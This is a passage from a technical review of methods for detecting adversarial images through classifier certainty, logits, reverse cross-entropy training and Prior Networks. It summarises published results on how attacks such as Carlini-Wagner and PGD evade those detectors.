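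Zhang and colleagues cannot compute a useful rate for ordinary large networks, so they estimate one for each incoming image by altering the image slightly and measuring how the margin changes. On ImageNet with the transformer ViT-B/16, their detector caught all the attacked images within a distance of 0.1 while rejecting 3.6% of clean ones. Spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, a distance of 0.1 is less than a tenth of one grey level per colour value.

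On CIFAR-10, with the convolutional network VGG16 and a limit of 0.5, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of clean images. Training the network on attacked images reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. This training gives clean images larger margins, which makes them easier to distinguish from images near the boundary.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports a similar pattern in networks trained to resist attacks. The paper sets a threshold on the logit margin that flags 95% of the clean images close to the boundary. Even the 99th percentile of the adversarial images' margins is far below this threshold. These adversarial images came from a search for the distance to the boundary, so they also stop near it.

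Results on ordinary ImageNet networks are less favourable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space*, attacked a 34-layer residual network and compared the logit margins of 500 clean images with those of attacked ones. Attacks that changed the images very little, such as Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), left low margins, whereas PGD produced high ones. But a small network they trained to recognise attacks from the logits alone was only 75.75% accurate on DDN and 60.61% on C&W, where guessing would give about 50%.

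Their C&W attack used κ = 1, which may explain much of the poor result. If only two classes have significant probability, a lead of 1 logit gives a certainty of 73%, close to the 75% mean that *Feature Squeezing* reports for ordinary ImageNet photographs. A small increase in κ can therefore hide an attacked image on ImageNet, but an MNIST image attacked with the same κ would still stand out because the mean certainty there is above 99%.

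The result for DDN is harder to explain, because DDN images should lie near the boundary. One possible reason is that the small network received 1,000 logits in a fixed order and had to learn to compare the largest two. Chen and colleagues also trained a detector on the gradient of a certainty loss with respect to the image, and it identified DDN images with 91.07% accuracy. This suggests that the classifier's output contains a usable signal and that the logit-based detector missed part of it.

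Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested plain certainty as a detector on CLIP-style models, which classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions such as "a photo of a ship". Their attacks included C&W and PGD. They caution that the model's certainty on an attacked image may not be unusual, because a successful attack can leave the model confident in its wrong answer.

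### Detectors that learn from attacked images

Many detectors learn to tell clean images from attacked ones by training on both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* compares how several of them perform on simple attacks and on C&W images made by an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

| What the detector examines | Simpler attacks | C&W on MNIST | C&W on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
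| The image, with a second neural network | nearly 100% caught | about 98% caught | 70% caught, 40% false positives |
| Inner layers, with a second neural network | 99% caught | not tested | 81% caught, 28% false positives |
| Inner layers, with a series of linear classifiers (first stage only) | 80% caught, no false positives | 62% caught, 37% false positives | 56% caught, 40% false positives |

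The simpler attacks were FGSM and JSMA for the two neural networks, and an older optimisation attack on ImageNet for the linear classifiers. The linear detector rejects an image if any stage flags it, so false positives accumulate. The false positive rate for the whole series was 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

C&W images from CIFAR-10 were hard for these detectors to recognise, and not because the detectors had trained on a different attack. The linear classifiers and the detectors that examine the image had both trained on C&W images, and the paper describes the same training procedure for the network that examines inner layers.

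Plain certainty appears to do much better on such images. By the same reasoning as before, an AUROC of 0.995 means that a detector with a 28% false positive rate catches at least 98% of attacks, compared with 81% for the network that examines inner layers. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different classifiers and separate runs of the C&W attack.

A detector can also succeed because of a property of the dataset that has little to do with the attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed detecting adversarial images with principal component analysis, which breaks images into patterns ordered by how much they vary across the training set. On MNIST, C&W images do have unusually strong components among the patterns that hardly vary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* attributes this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in real digits and which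 an attack usually makes slightly positive. The difference disappears on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, list C&W attacks among the most difficult to detect, but they reached AUROCs of up to 0.9973 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by running the C&W attack on each image and measuring how much the image changed. A C&W image already lies next to the decision boundary, so it needs only a tiny further change to get a different label, while a typical clean image needs a larger one. This method measures the distance to the boundary directly, whereas output certainty estimates it with far less computation.

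A stronger attack is therefore not necessarily harder to detect. Researchers usually call an attack stronger if it succeeds with less distortion, and low distortion leaves fewer traces for a detector that uses pixels or inner layers. But an attack that minimises distortion also has to stop near the boundary, where certainty is low.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the hardest attacks to detect vary with the detector. One method they tested comes from research on finding messages hidden in images and looks for unnatural patterns in the pixels. Its accuracy was 99.68% on PGD, 87.24% on C&W with κ = 1 and 65.62% on DDN. The order tends to be reversed when certainty is the detector, with PGD the hardest to detect. In Kalita and Singh's CIFAR-10 networks, certainty had an AUROC of only 0.370 under PGD, even when no pixel changed by more than 2/255.

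*SafetyNet* (2017) reports the same trade-off for a detector that examines a network's activations. Adversarial images classified with higher certainty tended to have more abnormal activations and were easier to detect. The paper therefore adds a rule that rejects uncertain answers, which greatly increased the share of attacks rejected when the attacker tried to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

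## Attacks that make the wrong answer look certain

Researchers usually run the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, which produces images next to the decision boundary. With a larger κ, the search continues past the boundary until the wrong class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. Certainty depends only on the differences between logits, so this margin guarantees a minimum certainty. An attacker can therefore evade a detector with any certainty threshold below 1 by making κ large enough, but a larger κ also requires a larger change to the image.

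### The minimum certainty that κ guarantees

Let t be the wrong class, zₜ its logit and K the number of classes. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(zₜ) gives the certainty as

pₜ = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(zᵢ − zₜ) over the other K − 1 classes)

If t leads every other class by at least κ, no term in the sum exceeds exp(−κ), so

pₜ ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−κ))

Certainty equals this minimum when all the other classes are exactly κ logits below t. If the search stops as soon as the lead reaches κ, certainty also cannot exceed 1 / (1 + exp(−κ)), because the runner-up alone adds exp(−κ) to the denominator.

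| κ | Minimum, 10 classes | Minimum, 1,000 classes | Maximum if the lead is exactly κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.003 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.993 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.749 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.957 | 0.99995 |

The guarantee is much weaker with 1,000 classes, but it assumes that all 999 other classes are equally strong. Usually only a few are strong, so the certainty is closer to the maximum.

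Pang and colleagues used κ = 10 in the attack that reduced certainty's AUROC to 0.000 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report certainties above 0.99 for the attacked images, as the bound implies. The AUROC also depends on the clean images, and a value of 0.000 means that nearly every clean image had a lower certainty than nearly every attacked one. On a network that gives most clean images a certainty above 0.9999, the same κ would give attacked images certainties similar to or slightly below those of clean images.

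Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. With ten classes, κ = 6.8 guarantees a certainty of 0.99, κ = 9.1 guarantees 0.999 and κ = 11.4 guarantees 0.9999. For each nine added to the threshold, the attacker has to raise κ by about 2.3 logits, but the detector also rejects more clean images. In the invented set of 10,000 images used earlier, a threshold of 0.99 already rejects 30% of the right answers.

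### How much more the image has to change

In the two-class linear model, the most efficient change shifts the margin by 0.56 logits per unit of Euclidean length, so an image with a starting margin of m has to move (m + κ) / 0.56. Raising κ to make the wrong answer more certain therefore adds proportionally less distance for images that were already hard to attack. For a starting margin of 1, raising κ from 0 to 5 increases the distance sixfold, from 1.8 to 10.7. For a starting margin of 10, it increases the distance by only half, from 17.9 to 26.8.

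Real networks should behave similarly, because Carlini and Wagner found that the wrong class's logit rises almost linearly between the original image and the attacked one. The correlation was above 0.9.

*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) gives the mean Euclidean distortion of Carlini-Wagner attacks at four values of κ.

| κ | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Traffic signs |
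|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.332 | 1.586 | 1.377 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 1.906 | 1.765 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 2.212 | 2.127 |
| 20 | 1.153 | 2.844 | 3.402 |

On MNIST, each extra logit of margin requires about 0.06 more distortion over the whole range, as a linear model would predict. On CIFAR-10, the added distortion per logit rises slightly, from 0.036 to 0.045. Raising κ from 0 to 10 increases the distortion by 39% on MNIST and 112% on CIFAR-10.

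Even after doubling, the distortion on CIFAR-10 is small. The figure of 0.332 at κ = 0 matches the mean of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner measured with pixel values from 0 to 1, so it is presumably on the same scale. If the distortion were spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value would change by about 1.5 levels on the 0–255 scale at κ = 0 and about 3.2 at κ = 10.

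The attack also takes somewhat longer. On their ordinarily trained networks, Pang and colleagues needed about 45 seconds per image for the smallest-change attack and about 65 seconds with κ = 10.

### Does evasion degrade the image?

In their 2016 paper on early detection methods, Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that attacked images are often easy to distinguish from clean ones if the attack stops when the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50%, because the classifier tends to be more certain about clean images. They then tested what happens when the attacker also has to produce a typical softmax output.

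The experiment used correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of how far each softmax output was from an equal split. In the restricted versions of the attack, it had 1,000 steps to produce an altered image whose divergence was within a given distance of the clean average.

| Permitted distance from the clean average | Mean Euclidean distortion | Largest change to a pixel | Success rate |
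|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that image quality must decline if the attacker wants a typical softmax output. An extra requirement can never reduce the smallest change that works, but how much it increases that change is less clear. Spread evenly over the image, the distortion rose from 2 levels on the 0–255 scale to between 5 and 13, and the upper end of that range may well be visible.

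However, stricter requirements did not consistently make the attack harder. Tightening the requirement from one standard deviation to half of one lowered the mean distortion, and tightening it further raised the success rate. If the means cover only successful attacks, the mean distortion may have fallen because the hardest images dropped out. The higher success rate suggests that the search often missed existing solutions.

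The requirement may also have obstructed the search. An image that changes gradually from one label to another must pass through a tie between the two, where the ten-class divergence is at most ln 10 − ln 2, or 1.61. Typical clean images probably have higher values, since the maximum is 2.30 and most clean images are classified with high certainty. If the search had to keep the output typical throughout, it could change the label only by jumping across the boundary in a single step. Some of the measured difficulty would then come from the search itself.

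Later experiments found that making the wrong answer look certain took much less distortion. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs on the Inception-ResNet-V2 network. Raising κ from 0 to 8 hardly changed the average distortion but made the certainty detector much worse. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC fell to around or below 0.5 as κ increased, and Bahat and colleagues describe the distortion needed to evade it as imperceptible.

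*Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) uses a stricter test, in which an attack succeeds only if the network gives a wrong answer with a certainty of at least 0.99. Attacks on an ordinarily trained network still succeeded very often when no pixel could change by more than 0.010.

Hendrycks and Gimpel accepted that attackers could already bypass the softmax detector. They recommended combining several detectors, so that an attacker would have to change an image more conspicuously to evade them all. The evidence for this is mixed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that detector-aware attacks defeated all ten detection methods it examined. According to Bahat and colleagues' summary, only one of the ten forced the attacker to make somewhat perceptible changes, and only on MNIST.

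Pang and colleagues had more success combining a certainty check with a kernel density detector. On their ordinarily trained networks, a detector-aware attack fooled the density detector on nearly every image, but the networks classified the resulting images with low certainty. When the attack also had to make the wrong class lead by 5 logits, none of its images fooled the density detector. They describe this as a limitation of that particular attack, and a better one might still succeed.

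### Certainty under projected gradient descent

An attack can produce high certainty without a setting like κ. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small FGSM steps, usually from a random starting point within the permitted distance ε of the original image. After each step, it limits each pixel's total change from the original to ε.

PGD does not stop at the decision boundary, because the loss it maximizes can still increase. That loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. It is 0.69 when the correct class ties with one other and the rest have negligible probability, and 6.9 when the correct class's probability has fallen to 0.001. The attack therefore uses its remaining steps to push the image deeper into the wrong class, even if the attacker knows nothing about certainty detectors.

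Kalita and Singh ran this attack on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, using ten steps of ε/4 on 500 test images per run. Certainty detected ordinary mistakes on these networks with an AUROC of 0.920, but its AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones was 0.370 at ε = 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. Some scores based on features or on comparisons of repeated predictions did much better on the same images.

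An AUROC of 0.370 means that, ignoring ties, the attacked image had higher output certainty than the clean one in 63% of random pairs. At 8/255, it did in nearly 98%.

Among the attacked images, wrong answers also tended to be more certain than right ones. Kalita and Singh ran a 20-step version on four of the networks. It changed the label of 98% of the images at 4/255 and practically all of them at 8/255. Certainty separated the few remaining right answers from the wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.10 and 0.06. This is consistent with the geometry, since an image that barely keeps its correct label is close to the decision boundary, while most of the mislabelled images are well past it.

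These results also bear on Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim about image quality. A limit of 2/255 on each of 3,072 colour values caps the Euclidean distortion at 0.43, the same as the mean distortion of their unrestricted attack. PGD images within that limit still looked more certain than clean ones in most pairs. At 4/255 the cap is 0.87, below all three means that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured for typical softmax outputs, and the attacked images looked more certain in almost 90% of pairs. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 2016 experiment substantially overestimated the distortion needed for high certainty.

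### Why reversing the threshold is no remedy

If attacked images get more certain answers than clean ones, a detector could reject the most certain answers instead of the least certain. Apart from ties, reversing a score changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a. The next table applies this to Kalita and Singh's networks and to the CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues attacked with the smallest-change Carlini-Wagner method.

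| What the detector has to find | AUROC, rejecting low certainty | AUROC, rejecting high certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| Carlini-Wagner images, smallest change | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.630 |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.895 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.977 |

The reversed detector works very well against the largest PGD attack but is nearly useless for everything the original detector found. It would also raise false alarms on the images the network classifies most accurately, since the most certain half of Gogulapati's test set contained only eight mistakes.

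A detector could reject answers with either very low or very high certainty. This would catch both smallest-change images and extremely certain PGD images, though it would still reject many good answers. An attacker can then aim for the range of certainty that the detector accepts.

*ML-LOO* (2019) tests images of this kind, with κ chosen at random for each image from the odd numbers between 1 and 29 so that the certainties of the attacked images were distributed much like those of the originals. If the two distributions match exactly, every certainty threshold flags the same share of clean and attacked images, the AUROC is 0.5, and no rule based on certainty alone can do better than chance.

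Three detectors that examine a network's internal features were also ineffective at detecting the mixed images. *ML-LOO* credits earlier researchers with observing that one of them, which measures local intrinsic dimensionality, fails when the certainty of Carlini-Wagner images varies. A detector tested at only one value of κ may therefore have learned to recognise that level of certainty rather than the attack.

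### What softmax saturation hides

Moving an image further into the wrong class barely raises certainty once it is close to 1. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, started with a photograph of an arctic fox that the network ResNet-50 classified correctly with a certainty of 0.99. They made three altered versions, and the network labelled each one "radio" with a certainty of 1.

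The largest logits of the three versions were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No genuine image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52 on this network, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. The three versions' logits were therefore far above the normal range and very different from each other, but their certainties were identical.

Certainty becomes exactly 1 because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the largest logit exceeds the second-largest by about 17. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gap must be about 37. The extra precision would still not separate the three radio images if their second-largest logits stayed in the normal range.

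Ozbulak and colleagues did not limit the distortion in these attacks, so the values of 500 and 4,000 do not show how high a subtle attack could push logits. They say that penalising distortion would make the change less visible without altering the results for logits and softmax outputs, but they give no measurements for this.

Saturation is another obstacle to a reversed threshold. An attacked image with a certainty of exactly 1 ties with every clean image that also rounds to 1, so any threshold must accept or reject them all. For Jaeger and colleagues' vision transformer, those clean images made up 82% of the test set.

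Certainty can also stay low when an attack makes the logits abnormally large. Suppose two classes have logits of 12 and 11.6 and all the others are near zero. The certainty is 0.60. If the attack raises the two logits to 120 and 119.6, the certainty is still 0.60, because the difference between them has not changed. Ozbulak and colleagues made images like this by raising the logits of two wrong classes together. A certainty threshold of 0.70 would catch these images, but their certainty doesn't reflect how abnormal the logits are.

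In both experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues tracked how often images made to fool the network VGG-16 also fooled ResNet-50. For images pushed towards one class, certainty on VGG-16 jumped to 1 almost immediately and stayed there while the share that fooled ResNet-50 kept rising. For images pushed towards two classes, certainty stayed near 0.6 while that share rose.

Carlini and Wagner found the same pattern when they varied κ. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial images that also fooled the other network rose linearly with κ until it was close to 100% at κ = 20. Certainty on the first network is already at least 0.9996 at κ = 10, so it can hardly increase over the second half of that rise.

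An attacker who cannot inspect the target network therefore has a reason to use a high κ even when there is no detector. But the bound on certainty applies only to the network used to make the images. The target network may be less certain of its wrong answer, so a detector there could still catch some of these images.

Training can also saturate a network. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network with its logits divided by a large temperature and then uses it without that division. Carlini and Wagner trained one at a temperature of 100. The absolute values of its logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Its probabilities for all but the predicted class mostly rounded to zero. The gradients that earlier attacks relied on did too, so those attacks failed.

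The Carlini-Wagner attack works on logits, and it still succeeded on every image against distilled networks. For randomly chosen target classes on CIFAR-10, distillation raised the mean distortion only from 0.33 to 0.60. Distillation would probably make a certainty detector worse even against attacks that aim for the decision boundary. If it makes the logits 100 times larger, an overshoot that would have produced a logit margin of 0.1 produces a margin of 10. When only two classes compete, this raises the certainty from about 0.52 to above 0.9999.

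### Tramèr's check on detection claims

Attackers can easily control certainty, so a certainty detector may do well in a test only because of the attacks the test used. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a way to judge whether a claim about any detector is plausible.

He treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either gives a label or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. He proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

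The new classifier runs the original system on the input image and returns the system's label if it gives one. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and returns that image's label.

The proof first shows that the search always finds an image the system accepts. The attacker has moved the clean image by at most ε/2, so the clean image lies within the search area, and the system accepts it. The proof then shows that any image the search finds has the correct label. Such an image is at most ε/2 from the attacked image, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of the clean image. The system is robust at that distance, so it can accept the image only with the correct label.

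Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct about half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. It may also reject many clean images, so its accuracy on clean images may be no better than the classifier's accuracy under attack.

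Neither construction is practical for ordinary networks, because a computer cannot reliably search all the images within a given distance. But both use an existing network and need no more training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit how robust classifiers can be, so a classifier with record robustness would be a major surprise even if it were impractical.

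To apply the check, Tramèr subtracts three published rates from 100%: the classifier's ordinary error rate, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks the detector misses. The remainder is the minimum accuracy these results imply. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the rates were 5%, 20% and 19% at a Euclidean distance of 4, which implies an accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of was 10% accurate under attack at a distance of 2.

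Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best available at the time. One of the 12, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, had ImageNet results that implied at least 76% accuracy at a perturbation size of 5/255, compared with 30% for his benchmark classifier. This was presumably their best detector, which uses principal components rather than certainty. The benchmark classifiers date from 2019 to 2021, so a current check would need newer ones.

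Tramèr considers it more likely that these papers overestimated their detectors' robustness than that they made an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, because most had tested only fixed attacks and attackers later broke several of the detectors. One paper claimed robustness on MNIST at a distance larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can often replace one digit with another.

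Detectors with mathematical guarantees gave much more modest results. One guaranteed 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, counting rejected attacks as successes. The best comparable classifier guaranteed 39% at 4/255, which closely matches the predicted factor of two in perturbation size.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector is robust. Pang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.995 for smallest-change Carlini-Wagner images means that the certainty detector caught at least 90% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. With an ordinary error rate of about 7%, that implies a classifier with an accuracy of at least 78%. If their images had a typical distortion of about 0.33, as Carlini and Wagner's did, the classifier would need this accuracy only at a distance of about 0.17. That would not be remarkable, since Tramèr lists a classifier with 66% accuracy at five times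 that distance. The claim therefore passes the check, but the same detector had an AUROC of 0.000 when κ was 10.

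## Reading the raw logits and training networks to be uncertain when attacked

An attacker can make a wrong answer look as certain as a right one, but the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, may still be unusual on an attacked image. A detector can measure that level without changing the trained classifier. Other defenses retrain the classifier to be less certain on attacked images.

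### What the level of the logits adds

Suppose a clean digit has a logit of 16 for its own class and 4 for each of the other nine, while an attacked digit has 9 for the wrong class and −3 for each of the others. The largest logit leads the rest by 12 in both cases, so both images have a certainty of 0.9999. But the largest logits themselves differ by 7, so a detector that reads them can tell the two images apart.

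Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, found differences of about this size in a convolutional network with 99.65% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They used three attacks and kept only the attacked images that the network misclassified. DeepFool, like the smallest-change Carlini-Wagner attack, searches for the nearest decision boundary and moves the image just past it.

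| Images | Mean of the largest logit |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5 ± 5.0 |
| Iterative FGSM | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| FGSM | 8.8 ± 2.6 |
| DeepFool | 3.4 ± 2.3 |

If the spreads are standard deviations and the values are normally distributed, the largest logit alone would detect these attacks with AUROCs of about 0.79 for iterative FGSM, 0.91 for FGSM and 0.99 for DeepFool.

Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attack can more easily make the network choose a wrong class by lowering the other classes' logits than by raising that class's own. The smallest logits were also lower on attacked images, which fits this explanation. However, Ozbulak and colleagues, who put no limit on distortion, produced attacked images with logits far above the normal range. A rule that flags only low logits would accept these images.

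Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a second network that takes all ten of the classifier's logits as input. It has three layers of 128 units and learns to output 1 if the classifier's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They tested it on the MNIST network and on a 28-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. The table compares the second network's AUROC with that of plain certainty.

| Images to detect | Certainty, MNIST | Logit network, MNIST | Certainty, CIFAR-10 | Logit network, CIFAR-10 |
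|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.856 | 0.979 | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.760 | 0.958 | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| DeepFool | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| Partly covered, misclassified | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.676 | 0.698 |

The logit network improved most on certainty for iterative FGSM on CIFAR-10, where most attacked images had higher certainty than clean ones. It did worse than certainty for DeepFool on CIFAR-10, where certainty already separated the images well, averaging 54.0% on attacked images and 94.8% on correctly classified ones.

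The differences matter more at a fixed threshold. With thresholds set to accept 95% of correct answers on MNIST, the certainty detector accepted 68.1% of the FGSM errors and the logit network accepted 8.7%. On CIFAR-10 they accepted 71.5% and 55.7%, so the logit network still missed more than half of the FGSM errors.

The last row covers images that the classifier got wrong after the experimenters pasted a small black square over them. The logit network was hardly better than certainty at detecting these errors. This fits Kalita and Singh's weak results for the maximum logit and the energy score on ordinary mistakes.

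The logit network was trained on the same attacks it was tested on. Its training set contained 5,000 clean images and 700 of each kind of bad input, including all three attacks. Aigrain and Detyniecki call this need for attacked examples one of the method's main drawbacks, and their results do not show how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack. They also did not test it on the Carlini-Wagner attack, where Chen and colleagues' logit-based detector did poorly.

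Aigrain and Detyniecki also did not test an attacker who knew about the second network. Such an attacker could compute gradients through it as easily as through the classifier, and search for an image that fools both.

### Making the wrong classes equally likely

Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability, however it divides the rest among the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one they call reverse cross-entropy. For L classes, it is

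loss = −(sum of ln pᵢ over the wrong classes) / (L − 1)

This loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 0 and every wrong class has a probability of 1/(L − 1). The network therefore learns to give the correct class the lowest logit. After training, Pang and colleagues reverse the sign of every logit, so the correct class has the highest logit and the wrong classes have roughly equal logits. If a photograph of a cat produces −10 for cat and 1 for each of the nine other classes, the reversed logits are 10 and −1, and the certainty is 0.9998.

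Suppose an attack now lowers only the cat logit. At the decision boundary all ten classes tie, so the certainty is 0.1 instead of 0.5. The attacker can avoid this low certainty by raising only the dog logit, but once the label changes to dog, cat stands out among the remaining classes. A detector can measure how much it stands out by rescaling the probabilities of the nine remaining classes to sum to 1 and computing their entropy. The entropy is at most ln 9, or 2.20, and it falls when one class stands out.

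Pang and colleagues tested this entropy, plain certainty and the kernel density detector on 32-layer residual networks. The attacker did not know about any of these detectors. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Attack and dataset | Certainty, ordinary training | Certainty, reverse training | Entropy, reverse training | Density, ordinary training | Density, reverse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
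| FGSM, MNIST | 0.797 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 0.715 | 0.926 | 0.914 | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| C&W smallest change, MNIST | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| C&W smallest change, CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| C&W κ = 10, MNIST | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.934 | 0.911 | 0.996 |
| C&W κ = 10, CIFAR-10 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.536 | 0.754 | 0.918 |

Reverse training made certainty much better at detecting FGSM images, but certainty still failed completely against the attack with κ = 10, because κ guarantees a minimum certainty regardless of how the network was trained. The entropy and density detectors both improved against this attack. The AUROC for entropy rose from 0.400 to 0.934 on MNIST and from 0.288 to 0.536 on CIFAR-10, which is still close to chance.

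The new training caused almost no loss of accuracy. The 32-layer network's error rate fell from 0.38% to 0.29% on MNIST and from 7.13% to 7.02% on CIFAR-10. A 56-layer network's error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.49% to 6.60%.

Pang and colleagues also tried the detector-aware attack that had fooled the density detector on nearly every image after ordinary training. After reverse training, the attack failed on 77% of MNIST images but only 12% of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, the attack's typical change per colour value rose from 1.26 to 3.89 levels on the 0–255 scale. Pang and colleagues describe the resulting noise as visible, though it is smaller than the 8 levels that Kalita and Singh's largest PGD attack allowed.

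### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

A network may give a certainty of 0.5 because an image is ambiguous or because it is unlike the training images. Prior Networks are designed to distinguish these cases. They output one positive number, α, for each class, and the probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the αs. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a density for every possible list of class probabilities. The larger the sum, called the precision, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around one list.

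With three classes, α values of 100, 100 and 100 give each class an average probability of one third, and so do values of 1, 1 and 1. The first set of values represents high confidence that the classes are equally likely, while the second makes every list of probabilities equally plausible. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. It is the entropy of the average probabilities minus the average entropy of the lists in the distribution, which is about 0.003 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

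A Prior Network computes each α as the exponential of a logit, so its class probabilities are the same as softmax's. Its precision is the sum that softmax divides by, and the logarithm of that sum is the energy score. Adding a constant to every logit changes this sum but not the ordinary training loss, so ordinary training does not constrain it. The Prior Network's loss does, which makes the overall level of the logits meaningful.

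Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, set one target for clean images and another for FGSM images made during training. In their example, the correct class has a target α of 101 for a clean image and 2 for an attacked one, and every other class has a target of 1. With ten classes, these targets give a certainty of 0.92 on clean images and 0.18 on attacked ones. The correct class has the highest target in both cases, so the network learns to classify attacked images correctly while signaling the attack with low certainty.

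The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's distribution and the target, and its direction matters. Earlier Prior Networks used the forward direction. When an image could belong to several classes, the average target then had a separate peak for each, and the network's distribution spread out to cover them all. The reverse direction averages the α values instead, which gives a single peak. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with unfamiliar images instead of attacked ones had error rates of 14.7% with the forward direction and 7.5% with the reverse, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network.

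The earlier paper *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) tested the idea against attackers unaware of the detector. It measured the share of attacks that both changed the label and escaped detection, at the threshold where this share equalled the share of clean images rejected. A joint success rate of 90% therefore means that even when the detector rejects 90% of clean images, 90% of attacks still change the label undetected.

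An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave high-entropy outputs on FGSM images, which made them detectable, but two iterative attacks reached joint success rates above 90%. Those attacks still reached 80% against a Prior Network trained to treat CIFAR-100 photographs as unfamiliar. Adding FGSM images to the training cut the highest joint success rate to 15%, and FGSM no longer succeeded. The error rate on clean images was 8.2%, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary network.

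An attacker who knows the method can try to swap the probabilities of the two leading classes and leave the rest unchanged, which changes the label but not the certainty or entropy. In the 2018 paper's tests, this attack almost always worked on the ordinary network, but it produced the chosen label on only 40% to 45% of images with Prior Networks. The paper concluded that attacks are not a great security concern if the detector uses appropriate measures of uncertainty.

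That conclusion was too optimistic. The 2018 attack on Prior Networks tried to swap the α values, but in 2019 Malinin and Gales found that swapping only the probabilities made a more aggressive attack. After 1,000 steps, the newer attack's joint success rate on CIFAR-10 was 25% against the Prior Network and 50%, the maximum for this attack, against ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Malinin and Gales describe the benefit as forcing the attacker to use more computation, and left the Carlini-Wagner attack to future work.

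### Evidential networks, then and now

Evidential networks use the same distribution but do not need unfamiliar images for training. They output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class and add 1 to get that class's α. When there is no evidence, every α is 1 and all possible lists of class probabilities are equally plausible. The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the α values, so with six classes it is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the evidence totals 54.

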